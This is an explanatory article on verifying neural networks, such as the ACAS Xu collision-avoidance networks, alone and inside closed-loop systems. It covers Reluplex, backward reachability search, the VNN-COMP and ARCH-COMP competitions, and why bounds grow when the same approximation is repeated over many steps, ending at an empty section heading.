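# Why safety verification of whole learning-enabled systems lags behind verification of their machine-learning components

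## Learning-enabled systems, and what it means to verify a part or the whole

A learning-enabled system is a machine, including its sensors and software, in which at least one part learned its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. That part, the learning-enabled component, is usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, often millions of them, until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Automated cars, drones and underwater vehicles use such components mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, like finding a pedestrian in a picture.

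Verification means checking a system or component against a specification, a precise statement of what counts as correct or safe behaviour. Engineers can verify a learning-enabled system at two levels. Component-level verification takes the network alone and proves or tests a property of its inputs and outputs. System-level verification proves or tests a property of the whole machine's behaviour over time, for instance that it never hits anything. Many researchers hold that system-level work has fallen behind, but whether they are right depends a good deal on whether verification means proof or testing.

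### From the camera to the brakes

A self-driving car approaching a stopped van on a city street is an example of a learning-enabled system. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2022) divides such a system into sensing, perception, planning and control. The sensors include cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and a unit that measures acceleration and rotation. A camera produces a grid of pixel values many times a second. The perception network turns each grid into output the rest of the software can use, such as a box around the van, the label "vehicle" and perhaps a distance.

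A state estimator then combines these detections with the other sensor readings into a running estimate of where the van is and how fast the gap is closing. Tang and colleagues count this step as part of perception, but unlike the network, it is often a conventional algorithm and it has a memory. The planner predicts where other road users will go and picks a trajectory, here one that slows the car and stops it behind the van. The controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands. The last part is the plant, which is the control engineer's word for the physical thing being controlled. Here it is the car's mass, tyres and brakes, described by equations of motion.

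Braking changes the next image, so the network's input depends on what the system did a moment before. Engineers call this a closed loop. End-to-end designs replace perception, planning and control with one network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands, but those commands still affect the network's later input through the physical world.

State estimation is needed because no sensor measures the full state directly. A single image gives the van's rough position but not its speed. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It alternates between predicting the state and correcting that prediction with a new measurement.

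- Prediction: from the last estimate, the filter computes where the van ought to be now. If the van was 40 metres ahead and the gap was closing at 10 metres per second, then a tenth of a second later it should be 39 metres ahead. The filter also widens its margin of uncertainty, since the prediction rests on an imperfect model of motion.
- Correction: a new detection puts the van at 38.6 metres. The filter moves its estimate part of the way, perhaps to 38.8. It moves further when its own prediction is uncertain, and less far when the detector is noisy. Then it narrows the margin. It also raises its estimate of the closing speed, because the van turned out to be nearer than predicted, and in this way a quantity that the camera never measured gets a value.

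If no detection arrives, the filter skips the correction and carries its prediction forward with a growing margin. One or two missed frames do little harm. After a long run of misses, the estimate is stale, and the margin may be so wide that the filter accepts a detection of another vehicle.

### A property of the network and a property of the car

Let N be the network, x an image, and ε a small number. Let s(t) be the state of the car and its surroundings at time t, meaning all the relevant positions and speeds.

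| | Component property | System property |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | For every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, N(x′) = N(x) | For every starting state s(0) in the allowed set, and every time t from 0 to T, s(t) lies outside the unsafe set |
| In words | No small change to this image changes the label | From no permitted start does the system reach a dangerous state before time T |
| Needed for the check | The network | The network, the rest of the software, the equations of motion and a description of the surroundings |

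The double bars stand for a distance between images, often the largest change in any single pixel. Researchers call the component property local robustness. Nobody can write a formula over pixels for "contains a pedestrian", so the specification uses the label of one chosen image and requires every image within a small distance to have the same label. A proof therefore covers only a small region around that image.

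VNN-COMP is an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. Each task consists of one network, one property and one time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives the example of a classifier of handwritten digits, a single input image and a value of ε.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system property for a cruise controller. A car travelling at about 30 metres per second follows another travelling at about 32, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres between them, when the front car begins to slow down. For the next five seconds, the gap must never fall below ten metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at its starting speed. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second.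 Checking the network alone cannot verify this property, because the gap also depends on how both cars respond to commands and to air drag.

Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, also distinguish specifications for a network, which usually constrain its outputs, from specifications for a control system, which constrain the states of the plant. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a rule against hitting pedestrians concerns the pedestrians' behaviour as much as the car's, so engineers have to examine the two together.

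### What proof, testing and falsification can conclude

A proof covers every case in the specification, including those nobody tried. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reserve the word "verification" for methods that provide this guarantee. In the simplest case, the method either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a specific input that violates it. In practice, the program may also run out of time before doing either. Checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows.

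For closed loops, most tools compute a reachable set, which is all the states the system can reach from the allowed initial states. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach them.

A method is sound if it never declares a property true of its model when the property is false. Soundness therefore doesn't cover differences between the model and the real system. For example, many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, and the two can disagree close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues had to revise their rules for judging counterexamples because of such disagreements. These discrepancies are far smaller than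 those between a wet road and the equations that model it.

Testing runs the network or the system on a finite number of cases. Any failure shows that the thing under test can fail, while a pass covers only that one run. Statistics allow a broader conclusion when the runs are drawn at random from the conditions of use. If 3,000 such runs all end without failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Coverage-guided testing instead picks cases that exercise more of a network's internal behaviour, by some measure. As Huang and colleagues explain the idea, higher coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected faults. It does not give a failure rate.

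Falsification is a search for failures in simulation. A program varies disturbances, such as sensor noise or the moment when a pedestrian steps out, and scores each run by how close the system came to violating its specification. A common score is the distance by which two vehicles missed each other. An optimiser uses the scores to choose the next run. A single violation shows that the simulated system is unsafe, but finding none does not prove that it is safe. Because the program selects for dangerous cases, the failure rate among them is not the failure rate on the road. Corso and colleagues treat estimating that rate as a separate task, with its own sampling methods for rare events.

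### Two detectors with the same score

A constructed example shows how much results for a component can differ from results for the whole system. Suppose a car has ten frames in which to detect an obstacle and crashes only if its detector misses all ten. Detectors A and B each miss 1% of frames.

Detector A's misses are independent, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. Detector B's misses all fall in 1% of approaches, such as those towards a white van in low sun, and it misses every frame of those approaches. It therefore causes a crash in one approach out of a hundred. Both detectors get the same score on a test set of single frames.

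Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Frames from one approach share the light, the obstacle and nearly the same angle, so one miss makes another more likely. Let c be the probability that a miss follows a miss. The share of approaches that end in a crash is then 0.01 × c⁹. This is about one in 50,000 when c is 0.5 and about one in 260 when c is 0.9, though the miss rate per frame is 1% in both cases. Testing on shuffled images doesn't measure c. A proof of local robustness doesn't determine it either, because consecutive video frames normally differ by much more than ε.

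A network can also fail its own specification while the system around it remains safe. Suppose a verifier finds a slight change to an image that turns the label "van" into "lorry". This is a genuine counterexample to the component property, but the planner brakes for vans and lorries alike, so the car stops in the same place. A single missed frame can also have no effect, because the Kalman filter bridges the gap. Passing or failing a component test therefore doesn't settle whether the system is safe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that even verified properties of a model give practical assurance only once somebody has connected them to the requirements of the system around it.

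### The claimed lag, and the case against it

Sasaki and colleagues write that most work on neural network verification deals with networks "in isolation", and that reasoning about networks inside physical systems remains a key challenge. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on networks that locate keypoints in images, makes the same criticism of the methods in VNN-COMP. Zheng and colleagues extend it to testing, arguing that accuracy, variety of inputs and neural coverage provide limited evidence about the safety of a system. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call the assurance of autonomous systems "unresolved" in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop with 30 participants.

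These statements are not fully independent, because Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University co-wrote the texts by Sasaki and Zheng and their colleagues and took part in the workshop. The statements are also experts' judgements of their own field, not counts of published work. Farrell and colleagues describe an exception, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables on the seabed. Engineers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar images and "aspects of the overall closed-loop system".

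People who work on testing report nearly the opposite imbalance. Engineers tested whole cars and aircraft long before either contained a neural network. Tang and colleagues found that most earlier surveys of automated driving treated the system as a whole, usually in a simulator, and neglected the differences between its modules. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), an interview study and survey of practitioners, software engineering researchers had already widely studied how to search for unexpected driving scenarios. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, whose complaints concerned the quality of the tests: too little variety in rare situations, a gap between simulator and road, and no comprehensive testing criteria.

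The contrary view is largely right about testing, and the claim of a lag holds up better when limited to proof. The basic reason, according to Corso and colleagues, is that these systems are often too complex to verify formally, which leaves simulation as the alternative.

Even for formal proof, the lag varies between kinds of system. *From Decoupled to Coupled* separates research on vision-based systems from research on controllers that receive the output of a state estimator. Those controllers are mostly small networks with a few layers and are relatively easy to verify. The cruise controller is one of them, since its network receives the true gap and speeds, with no camera, detector or filter in between. A proof about such a controller assumes good state estimates, so it doesn't cover the estimator or the errors that reach it from perception. In 2018, Huang and colleagues surveyed 202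 papers on the safety and trustworthiness of networks. Formal verification of learning-enabled state estimation as a system in its own right seems to have begun only in 2020, with a tracker that follows vehicles in aerial video.

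## ACAS Xu: collision-avoidance networks checked alone and then in simulated encounters

One of the most popular test cases for neural network verification is a set of 45 small controllers for ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic. Researchers have proved most of the properties they checked for these networks in isolation, but when they analysed whole encounters between two aircraft, they found near-collisions.

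### A table too large for the aircraft

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which engineers developed in response to midair collisions. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes in seven quantities about the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) and the intruder (the other aircraft):

- the distance between them
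- the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's nose
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speeds of both aircraft, which count as two quantities
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no turn. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

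The designers worked out the advisories in advance by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of successive decisions made with incomplete information. They stored the results in a table of scores for each advisory in each situation, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table takes up more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it.

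Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. They divided the table into parts so that each network could be small and fast, and in simulation the networks performed as well as the table. The benchmark has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and outputs five scores. Each has about 13,300 parameters, for a total of about 600,000. At four bytes per parameter, the networks need 2.4 megabytes, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report.

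Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the networks are continuous functions and could give wrong outputs for inputs that no simulation tested.

### Reluplex: a proof by cases

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. Both cases are linear. Fixing the case for all 300 neurons would therefore reduce the network to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could determine whether any input violates a given property. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

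Reluplex, whose name stands for "ReLU with simplex", puts off choosing between the cases for as long as it can:

1. The user writes down the opposite of the property. To prove that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in some region, the program searches that region for an input where it does.
2. The program represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out. At first it lets the two disagree.
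3. It changes variables one at a time, as the simplex method does, until all of them lie within their bounds. Then it repairs any ReLU whose two variables disagree, which may push other variables out of bounds again.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, the program splits the problem in two. It assumes in one branch that the sum is positive and in the other that it is negative.
5. Along the way it tightens the bounds on the variables. A neuron whose sum must be positive needs no split, and a branch with contradictory bounds is finished.

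If every branch ends in contradiction, no input violates the property, so it holds. If the program finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and whose output always equals its input. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at zero, so the output is too low, and the program raises it to 0.5. This requires one hidden neuron to output 0.5 while its incoming sum is still zero. The program fixes the mismatch by raising the sum to 0.5, which forces the network's input to 0.5 as well. The other neuron now has a sum of −0.5 and an output that is correctly zero, so the search ends without any splits.

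Verification can't always go so well, because the problem is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 if none is. One ReLU can therefore check one clause. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when the formula is satisfied, so a fast method for deciding whether a network's output can reach n would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

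On the ACAS Xu networks, however, the search stayed manageable because, after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often settled the rest. Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. The best of them answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

### Ten properties of a single advisory

The main experiment covered ten properties, some for nearly all the networks and some for only one.

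| | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
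| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
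| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. They are not quite mathematical proofs, because the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which introduces rounding error. Katz and colleagues monitored this error but say that monitoring it does not guarantee soundness.

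The violations of property 2 turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. The violation of property 8 was a real error in the network, which disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the plan was to retrain the network.

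They also tested one network's local robustness at five arbitrary inputs. At one input, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but some change of up to 0.05 did.

Property 3 shows how much a proof about one advisory leaves open. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder from the ownship's nose and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and let the speeds be in feet per second. The property in full is:

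If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The property requires the network to advise any one of four turns when the intruder is less than 1,800 feet away and flying almost straight at the ownship. The aircraft are then closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation, and two aircraft at the same altitude would do so in at most 0.7 seconds. The next advisory comes a full second later, and a strong turn moves the ownship only about 12 feet sideways in 0.7 seconds. For aircraft at the same altitude, the property can therefore hold at every input while a near mid-air collision still follows every time.

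Safety depends on whether the networks called for a suitable turn much earlier and kept to it. None of the ten properties covers this, since each concerns a single run of a single network. Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested combining their method with earlier work on the lookup table to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. The networks are still used as a component-level benchmark, for example in *MUC-G4* (2025), which presents a way to re-verify networks after compression.

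### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed complete encounters, starting when the intruder comes within range. Their assumptions favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps a constant speed and carries out every turn exactly and immediately, and the sensors have no noise. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

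Most closed-loop tools compute forwards from the initial states. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions because this left fewer cases to examine. They also rounded the state before each run of a network, with positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. A rounded state can take only finitely many values, so a computer can run the network on each one that matters, without any need to reason about the network's internals. Bak and Tran remark that a network with such a rounding step behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace.

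The search begins with all possible near mid-air collisions, divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout. For each group, the program computes exactly which states lead into it one second later under a given advisory. It keeps only those in which the network, given the rounded state, issues that advisory, then goes back another second from them. If no states are left in any group, no encounter in the rounded system ends in a collision. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

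A collision path found in the rounded system may result from the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they halved the rounding steps and searched again. They prove that this process eventually ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real counterexample in the original system. However, a safety proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original networks.

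They had set out to prove safety under all operating conditions. Instead, the search usually found a collision of the original networks in less than a minute. Four of the counterexamples are quite different from one another:

- A fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The networks call for a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. A longer range might prevent this.
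- An intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path. The networks then order it to turn right for almost a minute, which takes it back into that path, and the aircraft pass within about 250 feet of each other.
- The ownship flies at 964 feet per second, with 75 seconds until vertical separation is lost. The networks keep it turning right until the end, although stopping the turn a few seconds earlier would apparently have avoided the collision.
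- The intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right", at the moment when the intruder's direction passes directly behind the ownship and its numerical value flips from −π to π. Bak and Tran think that this jump in the input is the likely cause.

The rounded system is provably safe when the ownship's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, even the original networks allowed a collision.

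Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each, under the same assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When their vertical speeds differed, only about one batch in 14 contained any collisions. No simulated collision involved an ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found collisions at 882 and 964 feet per second.

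### Prototype networks and extreme speeds

The 45 networks are research prototypes. Katz and colleagues call them an "early prototype", and in 2017 the development of ACAS Xu still centred on the lookup table. The counterexamples are therefore not evidence that a fielded system is unsafe. They also do not show that compressing the table into networks caused the failures, because Bak and Tran did not test the original table in the same encounters. Some of the problems, such as the limited range, might affect the table too.

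The speeds are also extreme. In the encounter from behind, the ownship flies at about 68 knots and the intruder at close to the speed of sound. The networks' training range includes this combination of speeds, but it is presumably rare in the air. Designers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by risk, comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over a large set of realistic encounters. By this standard, a system can greatly reduce risk and still cause a few collisions. Bak and Tran accept that no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit the ownship.

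That defence works for the slow ownship that cannot get away, but less well for the encounter from behind, where the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the system had done nothing. An average over many encounters can hide such a fault. Whatever the status of the networks, checking them alone did not rule out these collisions. Katz and colleagues had fully proved six of their ten properties of the same networks five years earlier.

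### VerticalCAS in 2026

VerticalCAS is a related system that gives pilots climb or descend advisories instead of turn advisories. It is one of the 12 closed-loop benchmarks in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

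At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it, and 25 seconds remain until they meet horizontally. The specification requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet at each one-second step, but it covers only the first ten of those seconds.

An advisory allows a range of pilot responses. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at between a quarter and a third of gravity. The specification requires safety for every permitted acceleration, but the tools simplified this by assuming that the pilot either always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

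| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, obtained all eight results, each in under half a second. A third, JuliaReach, handled only the middle acceleration, and its results matched theirs. These times are far shorter than Reluplex's, but the networks are smaller and each run covers only a four-foot range of altitudes and a single climb rate.

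"Falsified" means that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically when at least 15 seconds remain before they meet, not that they collide. The ownship could still climb away in that time. Some of the failures are also not the networks' fault, because the strongest acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity. An ownship that starts 133 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second, is still only about 97 feet above it two seconds later even if it pulls up that hard from the first moment, so no network could pass this case. For a descent of 25.5 feet per second, the same calculation gives a violation, by half a foot, from the lowest starting position. The result depends on how the pilot responds only at 22.5 feet per second. As with property 3, a correct advisory can come too late, and only an analysis that includes the motion of the aircraft can reveal this.

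### When the intruder's position is uncertain

Like the network in the cruise controller, the networks in both closed-loop analyses receive the true positions and speeds, without sensor noise or estimation error.

Some work allows for error. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, bounded the outputs of networks inspired by ACAS X and computed all the ways an encounter could then develop. They proved some of these systems safe for aircraft whose motion stays within set limits, and found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the limits. Their method can also include pilot delay and sensor error. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) mentions another closed-loop analysis that lets both aircraft accelerate within a range, which accounts for uncertainty about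 motion but not measurement.

Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis allowed for error but was restricted in other ways. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal version of the system had fewer and smaller networks, and the two aircraft flew at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. The analysis still took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method handled the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute, but only for the rounded system with perfect sensors.

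Noise is easier to include in a simulation than in a proof. Earlier simulations of the compressed networks with uncertain sensing and control put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. As Bak and Tran point out, one can't tell from this figure whether the noise or the system itself caused the collisions. A proof that assumes bounded sensor error avoids that ambiguity, but it applies only if the estimator's error stays within the bound, and showing that it does requires verifying the estimator too.

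## Two annual competitions that show the distance between the levels

Two annual competitions show what verification programs can do at each level, across a broader range of applications than collision avoidance alone. In VNN-COMP, programs verify networks alone. ARCH-COMP, which belongs to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural network control systems, where programs must verify the network together with the plant it controls.

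In 2026, the largest network in VNN-COMP had 138 million parameters, while no controller in the ARCH-COMP category had more than a thousand neurons. This contrast exaggerates the lag, because a controller rarely needs to be large. But closed loops do add a difficulty, because the verification program has to start each step from its own approximate result for the previous one, and small errors can grow until the result is useless.

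### How programs bound a network's outputs

Reluplex worked with exact constraints and split the problem when it had to. Many newer programs first compute a rough bound on the network's outputs and refine it only where necessary. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe its two main techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound.

Bound propagation starts from the range of permitted inputs and computes limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. A program might have to prove that this output stays below 1.5.

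- Plain intervals fail. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the program concludes only that the sum is at most 2. It has allowed for both neurons reaching 1 together, which no value of x makes possible.
- Linear bounds succeed. Over this range, max(0, x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the program adds the two bounds, x cancels out and leaves exactly 1.
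- Branch-and-bound also succeeds. The program splits the range at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs zero and the other at most 1, so even plain intervals prove the property.

Linear bounds are rarely this tight. At x = 0, the line (x + 1)/2 gives 0.5, but the neuron outputs 0. These gaps add up in a deep network, so α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds. If that isn't enough, it splits neurons or input ranges and bounds each branch separately, dropping a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property.

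Each split can double the remaining work, so the program's choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal. Davis et al. (2026) found that lookahead, which tries out candidate splits before choosing one, consistently sped up both α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

Bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once. In 2026, VNN-COMP allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 tasks on the ACAS Xu networks. Some of those tasks had taken Reluplex more than a day.

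### Large networks, small perturbations

VNN-COMP has grown quickly. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), reports eight teams, 12 benchmarks in the regular track and eight in the extended track. The extended track is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), again reports eight teams, one of which withdrew, but the benchmarks rose to 16 regular and nine extended. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 programs for 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, which together contain 3,618 tasks on 553 networks.

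Four of the 2026 benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | One of the ten properties from 2017 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of a 32 × 32 image survives any change of up to 1/255 in each colour value |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label of an indoor object survives a camera movement of, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
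| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label of a photograph survives small changes to some or all of its 150,528 colour values |

In MetaRoom, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 0.01 millimetres in ten microseconds, but its next video frame might come a thirtieth of a second later.

The final scores don't show how many tasks remain unsolved. A program earns ten points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scale the results to give the best program on each benchmark 100, so a program can win while leaving many tasks unanswered.

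One of the new benchmarks shows more clearly how much difficulty remains. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers trained with methods intended to make them provably robust. In preparation, α,β-CROWN ran on 60,000 tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5% of all tasks and on 14% of those for the hardest network.

Two of the six networks had to tolerate changes of 8/255 in every colour value. They labelled 57 to 58% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only about 35%. Because it timed out on only about 1% of the tasks, most of the gap is not due to a lack of time. On roughly a fifth of the images, the network labelled the original correctly but would mislabel it after some permitted change, which a faster verifier could not fix.

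Some of the positive answers in VNN-COMP are also weaker than proofs. For some larger networks, NNV, a program from Vanderbilt University, uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which came twelfth in 2026, searches for violations and may report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

### The arithmetic of the deployed network

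Even a genuine proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, so a result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce different outputs on two machines. The differences are tiny in an ordinary network. But someone could build a network around a sum that changes greatly with the order of addition, so that the network behaves well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the machine that runs it. A proof about real numbers does not rule this out, nor does a proof about one machine's arithmetic if the network later runs on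 another.

Rounding also led VNN-COMP to change its rules on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property within a small numerical tolerance, so in principle one program could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overrule another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed software also rounds.

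Verifiers can contain ordinary bugs too. Brix and colleagues report that Marabou gave unsound results on vision transformers in 2024, because the optimisation software it called could report no counterexample where one was expected. Two benchmarks now test for such errors. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The organisers know in advance which half of the formulas have a solution.

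### From a single output to a closed loop

For a closed loop, a program has to bound the network's outputs again and again, each time for a new set of states:

1. It starts with the set of all permitted initial states.
2. It bounds the network's outputs over this set, for instance with linear bounds.
3. It assumes that the controller holds its output constant for one control period, often a tenth of a second. From the equations of motion, it computes a set that contains every state the plant can pass through in that time.
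4. It takes the set of states at the end of the period and returns to step 2.

The difficulty is that each set is somewhat too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

A one-variable loop shows how bad this can get. Let x be the distance from a target and u the controller's output. At each step, the controller sets u = −0.5x and the new state is x + u, so the distance halves. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

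Now suppose the program stores only the ranges of x and u, which are −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5. It then computes that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The program no longer tracks how u depends on x, so it includes the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, although the controller would output −0.5 when x = 1. Each later step multiplies the range by 1.5 again.

| Steps | True range | Range with x and u treated as independent |
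|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 |

The controller works perfectly, but the program's bounds still allow x to end up 58 times as far from the target as its farthest possible starting point. Tighter bounds on the network would not help, because the range for u was already exact at the first step.

### Keeping track of the correlation

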